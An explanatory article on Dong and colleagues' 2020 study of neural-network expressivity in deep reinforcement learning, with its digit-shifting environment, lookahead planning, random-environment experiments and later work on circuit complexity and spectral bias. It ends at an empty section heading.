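# Tengyu Ma and co-authors on the expressivity of neural networks for deep reinforcement learning

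## The question the paper asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, collects rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kefan Dong, Yuping Luo, Tianhe Yu, Chelsea Finn and Tengyu Ma of Stanford University argue that the best way to act in an environment can be far harder for a neural network to represent than the rules by which the environment changes. They also argue that, in such environments, a program that learns the rules and uses them to plan ahead can do better than one that relies on a network to store its behaviour.

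The paper's first preprint appeared on arXiv on 14 October 2019. A short version, *Bootstrapping the Expressivity with Model-based Planning*, appeared at a NeurIPS 2019 workshop, and the full paper followed at ICML in July 2020. The ICML proceedings list all five authors, but the preprint, last revised in September 2020, lists only Dong, Luo and Ma. The preprint's abstract also includes a hypothesis, absent from the proceedings abstract, that many real-world environments share the property in question. The proofs do not depend on this hypothesis, but much of the paper's practical interest does, because the proofs concern an environment the authors built for the purpose.

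### An environment and the best way to act in it

The paper describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor. The dynamics are a rule, f(s, a), that gives the next state when the program takes action a in state s. The reward, r(s, a), is a number the program receives for taking that action in that state.

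A cart moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The state s is the cart's cell, and the two actions are "stay" and "right". Under the dynamics, staying leaves s unchanged, and moving right adds 1, up to a maximum of 3. Each step that begins in cell 0 earns a reward of 0.5, each step that begins in cell 3 earns 1, and steps that begin in the two cells between earn nothing. The cart can stay in cell 0 and collect 0.5 per step forever, or cross the two middle cells and then collect 1 per step in cell 3.

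The better plan depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, sitting in cell 0 is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5, while setting off at once is worth 7.79. With γ = 0.5, the same two plans are worth 1 and 0.75, so the cart should stay put. The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), converts the discount factor into a number of steps, 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Rewards much more than H steps away hardly affect the total.

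A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A Q-function gives the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following some policy; Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy. For the cart with γ = 0.9, Q*(0, right) is 7.79 and Q*(0, stay) is about 7.51, the value of wasting one step and then setting off. Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(f(s, a), a′)

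An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. From cell 0, moving right gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to cell 1, where the best action has a value of 8.1, so moving right has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.79. A program that has Q* can look up the value of each action and take the one with the highest value, without planning.

A table of eight numbers holds Q* for the cart. In the environments that the paper's theory covers, the state is a real number between 0 and 1. There are still only two actions, the dynamics are deterministic, and the program is given the reward function. But no table can list infinitely many states, so the program has to store a function instead. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network.

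### Three families of methods

Textbooks divide reinforcement learning algorithms into model-based and model-free. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe model-based algorithms as estimating the environment, then optimising a policy as though the estimate were accurate. Model-free algorithms learn a policy or value function directly from the data. Dong and colleagues further divide model-based algorithms by what they use the learned dynamics for.

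| Family | What the networks store | What happens when it acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A policy, a Q-function or both | One pass through the policy or Q-network | DQN, SAC |
| Model-based policy optimization | The dynamics, plus a policy or Q-function | One pass through the policy or Q-network | SLBO, MBPO, MBSAC |
| Model-based planning | The dynamics | A search over sequences of actions | Random shooting, the cross-entropy method |

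DQN trains a Q-network and takes the action with the highest output. SAC trains a policy network alongside its Q-network. Algorithms in the second family use the learned dynamics to generate imagined experience, then train their policy or Q-network on it. This idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. MBPO is a modern algorithm based on Dyna, SLBO is an earlier algorithm by Luo, Ma and others, and MBSAC is a faster variant of MBPO that Dong and colleagues wrote for this paper. Once training ends, all three choose actions the way a model-free algorithm does.

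A planner uses the dynamics each time it chooses an action. Random shooting, for instance, tries many random action sequences in the learned dynamics, picks the one with the highest total reward, carries out its first action, and starts again from the new state. The cross-entropy method also samples sequences, but over several rounds it concentrates its sampling around the best ones found so far.

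For the question of what networks can represent, then, whether an algorithm stores a policy or Q-function in a network matters more than whether it is model-free or model-based. MBPO is model-based, but it still chooses actions using a network that stores a policy or a Q-function. If no network of that size can represent a good policy, perfect dynamics will not help. A planner needs a network only for the dynamics, because it chooses actions by search.

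### Looking k steps ahead

Planning over the whole horizon is expensive. With two actions, the number of possible sequences doubles with every extra step. A compromise is to search a few steps with the dynamics and let a Q-function estimate the rest. This is k-step lookahead. Starting from the current state s₀, the program looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₖ that maximise

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) + γᵏ Q(sₖ, aₖ)

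where each state comes from the one before it through the dynamics, sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, aₕ). It then carries out a₀. With k = 0 the formula reduces to picking the action with the highest Q. Each further step replaces part of the Q-function's estimate with rewards computed from the dynamics. BOOTS, the planner that the paper proposes, applies this search at test time to a Q-function that some other algorithm has already trained.

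(Readers who check the formula against the originals will find a discrepancy. The workshop paper includes γ in the one-step operation that lookahead repeats k times, while the preprint omits it there. The omission looks like a slip, because the preprint's own Bellman equation has the γ.)

The cart example shows why lookahead can make up for a poor Q-function. Suppose the stored Q has the correct value, 10, for cell 3 and zero for every other cell. In cell 0, with k = 2, the search cannot reach cell 3. Staying scores 0.95 and leaving scores 0.5, so the cart stays. With k = 3, the best plan that begins with a move right ends in cell 3 and scores 7.79, while the best plan that begins by staying scores about 1.36. The cart then acts optimally even though the stored Q is wrong in three of the four cells. This depends on having the right dynamics. If the program has learned f with errors, each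 error carries over into all the later states in the sum.

### Counting the pieces of a network

To compare a policy with the dynamics, the paper measures how complicated a function is by counting its straight pieces. This measure comes from the structure of ReLU networks, whose units each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, a unit's graph is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other, so it has one kink. A network with one hidden layer of d units outputs a weighted sum of d such functions. The sum can bend only where one of the units bends, so it has at most d kinks and d + 1 pieces.

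Further layers multiply the number of pieces. On each piece left by the first layer, the input to a second-layer unit is a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once. Each of the d units in the second layer can therefore break that piece in at most one new place, which turns one piece into at most d + 1. After L hidden layers of d units each, the maximum is (d + 1)ᴸ. Dong and colleagues take their bounds from Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, later showed that for one input, some setting of the weights attains this maximum, provided every layer has at least three units.

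We can count the pieces of a policy in the same way. With two actions, 0 and 1, a policy on the interval is a step function, and each piece is a stretch of states over which the policy picks the same action.

These bounds depend heavily on depth. To produce a function with 2²⁰ pieces, a little over a million, a network with one hidden layer needs 1,048,575 units. With two hidden layers, 1,023 units in each are enough, and with four, 31 in each. So a function with exponentially many pieces requires an exponentially wide network only if the depth stays fixed, and the paper states its result for networks of constant depth.

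A trained network of four layers and 124 units, though, will probably not produce a million pieces. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), weights that come close to the exponential maximum are numerically unstable, and a small random disturbance removes most of the pieces. With typical weights, each unit adds a roughly constant number of pieces along a line, so the total grows with the number of units, regardless of how they are divided into layers. The analysis suggests that this remains true during training. Expressivity, in the paper's sense, concerns only which functions a network of a given size can represent, whether or not training finds them. The typical count implies that the functions found by training will usually be simpler than the most complex ones the network can represent.

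### What was new in 2019

Researchers had long compared model-based and model-free learning, mostly by how much data each needs, and Dong and colleagues review three lines of this work. In tabular problems, where the states are few enough to list, the best known guarantees for the two approaches differed only by a factor polynomial in the horizon, and the clearer difference was in memory. For the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht had proved in 2018 that the data gap grows in proportion to the number of state dimensions. Most of that gap comes from the amount of feedback, since a model-based learner receives one number per dimension at each observed step and a Q-learner receives only one number in total. In 2019 Wen Sun and colleagues had proved an exponential gap for a broader class of problems. However,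 their proof used sparse rewards, and their definition of a model-free method required its candidate functions to match the possible optimal value functions exactly, which large neural networks do not do.

The tabular comparison now favours model-based methods. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms attain the best possible data efficiency whether the learner can query a simulator at will, must explore for itself, or has only a fixed set of past records. Many classical model-free methods, including standard Q-learning, fall short in some regimes. It is not yet known whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones in every regime while still using less memory.

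Dong and colleagues asked a different question, about what a network can represent. If it cannot represent the best policy, more data will not help it do so. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, class this as approximation error, which arises when the available class of functions contains nothing close enough to the target. The other two usual sources of learning error are imperfect optimisation and limited data, and earlier theory had concentrated on those. But Zhu and colleagues also object to treating expressivity and data as separate subjects. A complicated target calls for a larger class of functions, and a larger class takes more data to search, so on their account the difficulty of representing Q* is one of the reasons model-free methods need more data. That seems right, and the appendix of the 2020 paper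 partly supports it by proving an exponential lower bound on the data that Q-learning with neural networks needs. Their other complaint, that counting pieces is neither rigorous nor general, is half right, because the count is rigorous for ReLU networks with one input but of little use for anything else.

The idea that simple dynamics can have complicated consequences was not new either. Dong and colleagues credit it to Koller and Parr's 1999 paper, *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*. A factored MDP describes each state by a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues give the example of an administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time. Whether a machine works at the next step depends on its current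 state, its neighbour's state and whether it is rebooted. In their four-machine version, a working machine that nobody reboots keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. A few such probabilities describe the dynamics of the whole ring, but the value of a state has no such short description, because one failure endangers the next machine, which endangers the one after it. Koller and Parr explained in a 2000 follow-up paper that the value depends on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward.

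Dong and colleagues added the neural network and the continuous state. Koller and Parr's complexity comes from having many interacting variables, but Dong and colleagues find a gap with only one variable, even when the dynamics are continuous, with no jumps. They claim theirs is the first theoretical study of neural-network expressivity in deep reinforcement learning. They do not claim that Q* is always more complicated than the dynamics. The dynamics can be more complicated when, for instance, some part of the state changes in an intricate way but does not affect the reward.

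Koller and Parr also held that in many factored problems the value function, though it has lost its exact structure, is close to a sum of simple functions of a few variables each, and they built an algorithm on that approximation. A function that is very complicated when written out exactly can still have a simple approximation that works almost as well. To show that networks will struggle, one therefore has to count the pieces of Q* and also rule out every simpler function that would lead to nearly the same reward.

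## The proof that a simple environment can need a complex policy

Dong and colleagues prove their claim by building an environment with one state variable, two actions and dynamics that can be written in two lines. The construction is easiest to follow when the state is written in binary.

### An environment that shifts binary digits

The state s is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In binary, 0.625 becomes 0.101, since 0.625 = 1/2 + 1/8. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and taking the result "mod 1" discards whatever ends up in front of the point. For an effective horizon of H, the dynamics are

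f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

Action 0 shifts the digits left and drops the first one. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the H-th place. The graph of f(s, 0) has two straight pieces and the graph of f(s, 1) has three, however large H is.

The reward is the first digit of s, which is 1 whenever s is at least one half. Action 1 reduces the reward by 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H), which is about 0.077 when H = 10.

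Every digit eventually reaches the front, where a 1 earns a reward and a 0 does not. If a 0 is about to move into place H, action 1 turns it into a 1, which reaches the front H steps after the action. For H = 10, that reward is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 when discounted to the time of the action, well above the penalty for taking action 1. The flip increases the total discounted reward whenever γ is above 2/3, which matches the paper's assumption that H is greater than 3.

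If a 1 is about to move into place H, action 1 turns it into a 0 and carries to the left. The carry would help only when the digit just ahead is a 0. The 1 then moves forward one place and its reward comes a step sooner, for a gain of γ^(H−1) − γ^H. The penalty for action 1 is exactly twice that gain, so action 1 is never worthwhile here.

The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0, since the shift moves that digit into place H. As s runs from 0 to 1, this digit alternates between 0 and 1 on intervals of width 2^(−(H+1)), so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for H = 100. Q* is even more complicated, since it depends on every digit of s and its graph is a fractal with no slope anywhere.

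With H = 4, γ is 0.75 and action 1 costs 0.211. Starting from s = 0.625, the optimal policy finds a 0 in the fifth place at every step, so it always takes action 1:

| Step | State | In binary | Reward after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.10100 | 0.789 |
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.01010 | −0.211 |
| 2 | 0.6875 | 0.10110 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.01110 | −0.211 |
| 4 onwards | 0.9375 | 0.11110 | 0.789 |

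The discounted total is 1.984. A program that always takes action 0 collects a reward of 1 at steps 0 and 2, and the state then stays at 0. Its discounted total is 1.5625.

### What a simple policy loses

Dong and colleagues' main theorem shows that near-optimal policies must also be complex. When start states are uniformly random, any policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward must have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A Q-function that yields such a policy also needs exponentially many pieces, because with two actions the policy has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function.

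The proof divides the states into 2^H cells of equal width. Within each cell, digit H + 1 is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, so a policy that takes one action throughout the cell is wrong on half of it. A policy with few pieces takes a single action throughout nearly every cell. The proof counts only the cells where digit H is 1, because a carry cannot reduce the loss there. In those cells, each wrong action lowers the return by at least 0.366 when H is above 500.

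The last step is to show that the program cannot steer towards states where its policy is right. Doubling stretches each cell to twice its width, so states that start evenly spread stay evenly spread. The policy can disturb this only where it switches from one action to the other, and each switch affects at most two cells. With z pieces, the share of states disturbed after h steps is at most 2hz/2^H. For H = 100, a policy with a million pieces disturbs less than one part in 10²⁰ of the states over a thousand steps.

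How much reward is at stake? The paper does not say, but the formulas above are enough to calculate it. Under the optimal policy, the first H steps pay 1/2 on average, because they use digits that were already there. Every later step pays 1, and the program pays the cost of action 1 half the time. The optimal value, averaged over start states and multiplied by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ^H)/2 + 2γ^H − γ^(H−1)

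For H = 10, the optimum is about 6.36, and always taking action 0 earns 5.0, which is 79% of the optimum. As H grows, this ratio falls to about 73%.

The evenness argument also gives a stronger result than the theorem. If the states stay evenly spread, the first digit is 1 half the time, so a policy with few pieces earns about 1/2 per step, the same as always taking action 0. More exactly, a policy with z pieces earns at most H/2 + 2zH²/2^H. For H = 100, reaching 92% of the optimum then takes about 8 × 10²⁶ pieces. A Q-network with four hidden layers would need more than four million units per layer to produce that many. A policy of any ordinary size can earn only about 74% of the optimum. The theorem is much weaker at short horizons. For H = 10, even this formula shows only that policies with six pieces or fewer cannot match the optimum.

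The paper's appendix also proves an exponential bound for a version of the environment without jumps in the dynamics. In the original environment, a tiny change in s near one half sends the next state from almost 1 to almost 0. In the appendix's version, the policy handles the wrap-around by choosing among five actions, and any result outside the interval becomes 0 or 1. This bound holds only for policies that earn at least 99% of the optimum.

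### Why exact answers do not rescue Q-learning

Dong and colleagues also consider a learner with an unrealistic advantage, an oracle that gives the exact value of Q* for both actions in each state the learner visits. The learner fits an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer to these values, choosing the network with the smallest total weight among those that fit perfectly.

Even an infinitely wide network needs at most 32n + 1 active units to fit n answers, because any two units that bend close together between neighbouring data points can be replaced at a lower total weight. Its policy then has at most 64n + 4 pieces. By the main theorem's argument, n must grow exponentially with H before the policy reaches 99% of the optimum.

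This limit applies to one way of fitting the data. The answers contain enough information that a learner that considered rules of the form "look at digit number m" could find the right rule from a handful of answers.

### Trading network size for search

Dong and colleagues prove that if the program instead has the correct dynamics and uses k-step lookahead, a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for optimal behaviour. With H = 10 and k = 3, that is 256 pieces, compared with 2,048 for the optimal policy.

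The proof uses a crude Q-function that assigns 2/(1 − γ) to states in which the last k of the first H digits are all 1, and zero to every other state. From any starting state, exactly one sequence of k actions leads to such a state, and that sequence is optimal. The value is large enough to outweigh any rewards along the way, so the search picks that sequence. The Q-function doesn't need to encode which digits to flip, because the search finds them.

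Each extra step of lookahead halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of action sequences. Trying every sequence means testing 8 for k = 3 and 1,024 for k = 10. For H = 100, replacing the Q-function almost entirely would mean testing about 10³⁰ sequences. The paper suggests approximate searches such as the cross-entropy method, but the theorem does not show that they would find the one good sequence.

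A program designed for this environment could avoid the search. If it simulates action 0 for H steps, the original digit H + 1 moves to the front, and the reward reveals whether that digit is 0 or 1. When H is 100, this takes a hundred uses of the dynamics instead of a search through 10³⁰ sequences. This method depends on knowledge of how the environment works, which a general planner doesn't have.

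Accuracy also matters, because any error in the state doubles at each step. With H = 10 and k = 3, an error of about one ten-thousandth grows to the width of a cell, and the Q-function can then give the wrong answer. The theorem assumes exact dynamics, so it shows what a planner could do with a perfect model, but not how well it would do with a learned one.

### Depth, and the form of the input

The impossibility result holds only for networks whose depth stays fixed as H grows. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a network about H layers deep can represent Q* by applying the Bellman equation once per layer. They tried such networks and found them hard to train even on a toy problem. For networks this deep, the difficulty is therefore in training rather than representation, and the theorem does not address training.

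The result also depends on giving the network s as a single number. The optimal value of a state in this environment is a constant plus a weighted sum of its binary digits. If each digit were a separate input, a network with no hidden layers could compute that sum to any chosen number of digits, and the optimal policy would depend on only one input. The difficulty for a shallow network is extracting the hundredth binary digit from a real number.

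### Boolean circuits and the parity example

Zhu and colleagues object that this class of environments is restrictive, and they use Boolean circuits instead of counting pieces. A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and combines them with AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A function counts as easy if constant-depth circuits can compute it using a number of gates polynomial in the number of input bits.

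In their introductory example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the only reward is for being in the state where every bit is 0. The dynamics and the reward are both easy to compute. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so 1100 can reach 0000 in one action but 1000 can never reach it. A circuit must therefore compute parity to tell whether a state has any value, and a classic theorem of Furst, Saxe and Sipser shows that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot do this.

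Their main result concerns a larger family, which they call majority MDPs. A pointer moves along a string of bits, and at each position the program can flip the bit or move on. It earns rewards once the string matches a target and the pointer has reached the end. The optimal value depends on how many bits are wrong, so computing that value would reveal whether more than half of them are, which is also too hard for these circuits to determine. The result holds for every target and every order in which the pointer can visit the positions. With high probability, it also holds when a random condition controls when flips take effect.

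In both examples, though, acting well is easy. In the parity environment the program can flip any two 1s, and in a majority MDP it can flip any bit that differs from the target. These examples show that Q* can be harder to represent than the dynamics, but unlike the 2020 theorem, they do not show that a good policy is hard to represent.

Applying the circuit results to neural networks raises a further problem. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that networks of constant depth and polynomial width can compute majority, and can therefore represent the dynamics, the optimal policy and Q* of every majority MDP. A unit in a network adds up all its inputs at once, which an AND or OR gate cannot do. The parity example also fails to show a gap for networks, because its optimal value depends only on the number of 1s and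 one hidden layer with roughly n units can represent it. Circuits are a more general measure than pieces, but the gap Zhu and colleagues prove for circuits disappears for networks.

### From dynamics to policy to value

Feng and Zhong look for environments that are hard for networks too, and argue for an order of difficulty: the dynamics are easiest to represent, then the optimal policy, then the optimal value function. (They also write that neither earlier paper considers policies. That is wrong about the 2020 paper, whose main theorem is about policies.)

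One of their environments encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a logical formula. The state contains the formula. At the first step, the program either gives up, for a reward of 0.5, or starts setting the variables one at a time, for a reward of 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula. The dynamics only record each choice, but the best first action depends on whether the formula can be satisfied. Computing the optimal policy or Q* is therefore NP-complete, among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

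In a second environment, the optimal policy is easier to compute than the value. The state contains a Boolean circuit, each action evaluates one gate, and the program earns a reward if the circuit outputs 1. Feng and Zhong prove that shallow circuits can compute the dynamics and the optimal policy. Computing the value at the start, however, requires predicting the circuit's output. That problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such problems are probably hard to split into parts that can run in parallel.

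The results extend to networks with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. They depend on the assumption that constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot solve problems as hard as these. Complexity theorists widely believe this assumption, but the 2020 theorem does not depend on it.

Half of the proposed order is close to a general law. Given Q*, one finds the optimal policy by comparing the values of the actions, so the policy cannot be much harder than Q* unless there are too many actions to compare. The other half has exceptions. Feng and Zhong call environments with complicated dynamics and no rewards pathological, which seems too dismissive. Dong and colleagues allow for an exception when an intricate part of the state has no effect on reward, and this happens in ordinary tasks,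 such as driving past trees whose leaves move in the wind.

The 3-SAT example also weakens the practical case for planning. A planner with a perfect model of the dynamics still has to find out whether the formula can be satisfied, and simple dynamics do not make that quick. Feng and Zhong treat the difficulty of planning as a separate kind of error, but for someone choosing an algorithm, it matters alongside the other errors.

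### Theory since 2025

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) narrows these claims. It distinguishes the complexity of the optimal value function from that of the optimal policy, which it measures by the regions where each action is best. Under regularity conditions common in structured problems, the number of actions limits the policy's complexity, while the value function's complexity can keep growing with the state space. This supports ranking the policy as less complex than the value function. It also suggests that the digit-shifting environment is unusual, because it has 2^(H+1) regions with only two actions.

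Imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, can reverse that order. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) construct environments where the observations contain a lot of irrelevant noise and the expert's choices depend on it. Any set of policies that includes every such expert must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional set of Q-functions is enough for all of them. This does not contradict Feng and Zhong, who need to represent only any one optimal policy. An expert's policy can include arbitrary choices that don't affect the reward, and those can be the hardest part to represent.

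*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a positive result for problems with many state variables, where the usual concern is that network size must grow exponentially with the number of variables. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, which considers a single state variable and a network of fixed depth as the horizon grows.

The question of depth also arises in training language models, where a network called a critic estimates how well an attempt is going, usually in a single pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue from the theory that a fixed number of layers may be too few for this, so larger critics of the same kind would help little. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model would solve a mathematics problem, given part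 of its solution. Over ten random seeds per size, the larger critics were not reliably more accurate. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving an estimate improved more with size and varied less between seeds.

Writing out the reasoning adds sequential computation, much as extra layers would, so the result fits the theory. But the reasoning critics were also trained on examples written by GPT-5, and their prompts included the size and average success rate of the model they were evaluating. Either advantage could explain some of the improvement. The theory also doesn't show that predicting success on these mathematics problems is a hard case, because its proofs are about environments constructed to be hard.

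## Tests on random one-dimensional problems

The proof covers only one hand-built environment, and a small change to its dynamics might make the optimal policy simple again. Dong and colleagues thought that a general theory of Q* under random dynamics would need deep mathematics, so they generated environments at random and counted the pieces of their optimal policies.

### Counting pieces in random environments

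The random environments have the same states as the constructed one, the numbers from 0 to 1, and the same choice of two actions. Episodes last ten steps, and the reward at each step is the state itself. Under each action, the dynamics are a continuous line made of three straight segments. (The main text of the paper allows up to four segments, but the appendix fixes the number at three.)

The first generator, RAND, places two kinks at random positions, picks a random output for each kink and each end of the interval, and connects these points with straight lines. It does this separately for the two actions. The second generator, SEMI-RAND, always puts the kinks at 1/3 and 2/3. It draws the outputs at 0 and 2/3 from the range 0.65 to 1, and the outputs at 1/3 and 1 from the range 0 to 0.35. Every SEMI-RAND graph therefore falls, rises and falls again, with an average steepness of about 2,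 the same as in the digit-shifting environment. Dong and colleagues chose this design to make complicated policies more likely.

With one state variable and ten steps, a program can compute Q* exactly. When one step remains, Q* is the reward, which is a straight line. Each application of the Bellman equation substitutes the dynamics into the current Q-function and takes the higher of the two actions' values at every state. The result is always piecewise linear, so the program stores only the kinks and the values at them. Before counting the segments, it merges neighbouring ones with the same slope.

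Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 environments from each generator. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of the RAND environments and more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the SEMI-RAND environments. The RAND result is better evidence that such complex policies are not freak cases, because SEMI-RAND was built to produce them. A rate of 8.6% is far too high for an event with probability zero. Still, more than 90% of the RAND environments had optimal policies with 100 pieces or fewer, at least at this short horizon.

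For their training experiments, the authors used one SEMI-RAND environment with these dynamics:

| Current state | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state after action 0 | 0.690 | 0.131 | 0.907 | 0.079 |
| Next state after action 1 | 0.865 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.053 |

The first few policies are simple enough to work out by hand. The action does not affect the current reward, so with two steps left the better action is the one that leads to the higher next state. This is action 1 for states below about 0.339 and action 0 for states above it, so the policy has two pieces. With three steps left, a higher next state is no longer always better. The value of the next state falls from 0.87 at state 0 to 0.47 at 1/3, climbs to 1.57 at 2/3 and drops to 1.08 at 1. Choosing the action whose next state has the higher value gives a policy with eight pieces. With ten steps left, the policy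 has 765 pieces and Q* has about 40,000, having roughly tripled with each step. This example is fairly mild, since most SEMI-RAND policies have more than 1,000 pieces.

These counts describe exact optimal policies. For the constructed environment, the main theorem also rules out simpler policies that get nearly as much reward, but there is no such result for the random environments. A 765-piece policy might have a 20-piece approximation that gets almost the same reward. The evidence that simple policies get less reward in the random environments comes from training.

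### What happened in training

Dong and colleagues trained DQN with a single hidden layer of various widths, up to 16,384 units. Even the widest network did not find a near-optimal policy after a million episodes. The model-based algorithms SLBO and MBPO, with networks 512 units wide, did not find one either.

A planner did much better, reaching the optimal reward with the least data. It learned the dynamics with a network of only 32 hidden units and tried every possible sequence of actions before each move. BOOTS with k = 3 came close to the optimum, using a dynamics network of the same size and a DQN Q-network of just 64 units.

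Dong and colleagues concluded that DQN had reached a fundamental limit on what its network could approximate. Their own piece counts make this hard to believe. A network with one hidden layer of 16,384 units can have at most 16,385 pieces, too few to reproduce Q* exactly, but a program needs only the sign of Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0) to act optimally. If Q(s, 0) is zero everywhere and Q(s, 1) zigzags across zero 764 times, the greedy policy has the required 765 pieces. This takes a hidden layer of only 764 units, and the widest DQN network had more than twenty times as many.

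Q-learning aims at Q* itself, not at the most convenient function with the same greedy policy. Still, with about twenty pieces available for each piece of the policy, a good approximation to Q* should exist as well. In contrast, MBPO's Q-network, with one hidden layer of 512 units, can produce at most 514 policy pieces, so it could not have matched the optimal policy exactly. It is unknown whether the missing pieces would reduce the reward much.

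Two training settings are other possible causes. DQN used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while the small dynamics networks used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight and often makes faster progress. DQN's memory held only the latest 10,000 steps, or 1,000 of the million episodes.

The success of BOOTS also does not show whether the problem is expressivity or training. A 64-unit Q-network has at most 65 pieces. Passing it through three steps of three-piece dynamics can multiply that by 27, to 1,755, even before the search compares action sequences. Lookahead could therefore supply pieces that the network cannot represent, but it would help in the same way if the network could represent them and had not learned them in training.

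### Slow learning of fast wiggles

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) give the main rival explanation in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*. They adapted the random environments to have ten kinks instead of two and trained a four-layer network with 400 units per layer. After 400 passes through the data, the network's Q-function was still far too smooth.

Yang and colleagues tested whether Q-learning caused the underfitting, since it trains a network partly on its own estimates. They trained the same network directly on the correct values of Q* instead. It still underfitted after 400 passes, and so did a network with twelve layers. The original four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so a lack of capacity cannot have caused its earlier failure.

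Their explanation is spectral bias. Any curve can be written as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast, and gradient descent tends to learn the slow ones first. In the standard theory, which treats very wide networks, the error in each component shrinks separately:

error after t steps = e^(−ηλt) × initial error

Here η is the learning rate, and λ depends on the component and the network's architecture. For ordinary ReLU networks, λ is much smaller for fast waves. A component with a λ a hundred times smaller than another's takes a hundred times as many steps to shrink its error by the same factor.

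Longer horizons make this worse because each application of the Bellman equation composes the Q-function with the dynamics again, which adds higher-frequency variation. In Yang and colleagues' random environments, the share of the optimal value function's variation at high frequencies grew with the horizon. It also grew when they fixed the horizon at 200 steps and raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99.

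They write that high frequencies need exponentially more training steps, which overstates the theory they cite. In that theory, λ falls no faster than a power of the frequency, so the number of training steps also grows at most as a power. The exponential growth comes from the horizon. If each extra step in the horizon triples the number of wiggles, training time can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the network has ample capacity. To someone with a fixed computing budget, the two explanations can therefore look alike.

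Yang and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with Fourier features, which are sine waves of the input at a range of frequencies, so the network does not have to build high-frequency waves out of straight lines. This version fitted the toy problem in 400 passes. On simulated control tasks, it matched an ordinary network's performance using a quarter as many training updates on a walking task and a sixth as many on a four-legged running task.

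Adding high frequencies has a drawback, because the targets in Q-learning are noisy and a network that easily learns high frequencies also learns the noise. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) tested a related method that feeds a Q-network polynomials of the state. With polynomials up to degree 4, the network balanced a pole on a cart very well, but with degree 8 its performance collapsed. On the harder task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the network found a better policy with degree 8 than with degree 4.

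Later work supports spectral bias in general but limits where the theory behind it applies. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, says the explanation based on λ holds for some architectures and situations. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the kinks of ReLU units weaken the bias. It also reports that high-frequency error often remains after the overall training error has levelled off. This matters for the DQN result because a flat training curve is easily mistaken for a sign that the network has reached its limit.

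Yang and colleagues did not rerun the original experiment, though. Their data covered 1,000 evenly spaced states, so a good fit does not show that the network captured detail between those states. They also measured how closely the toy networks matched Q*, not how much reward the resulting policies earned. Slow learning explains the DQN failure better than limited capacity does, but nobody has shown that more training or a better optimiser would have fixed that network.

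All this casts doubt on the authors' explanation of why DQN, SLBO and MBPO failed. It doesn't affect the main theorem, which covers every network of a given size however long it is trained, or the exact piece counts for the random environments.

### Do bigger value networks help?

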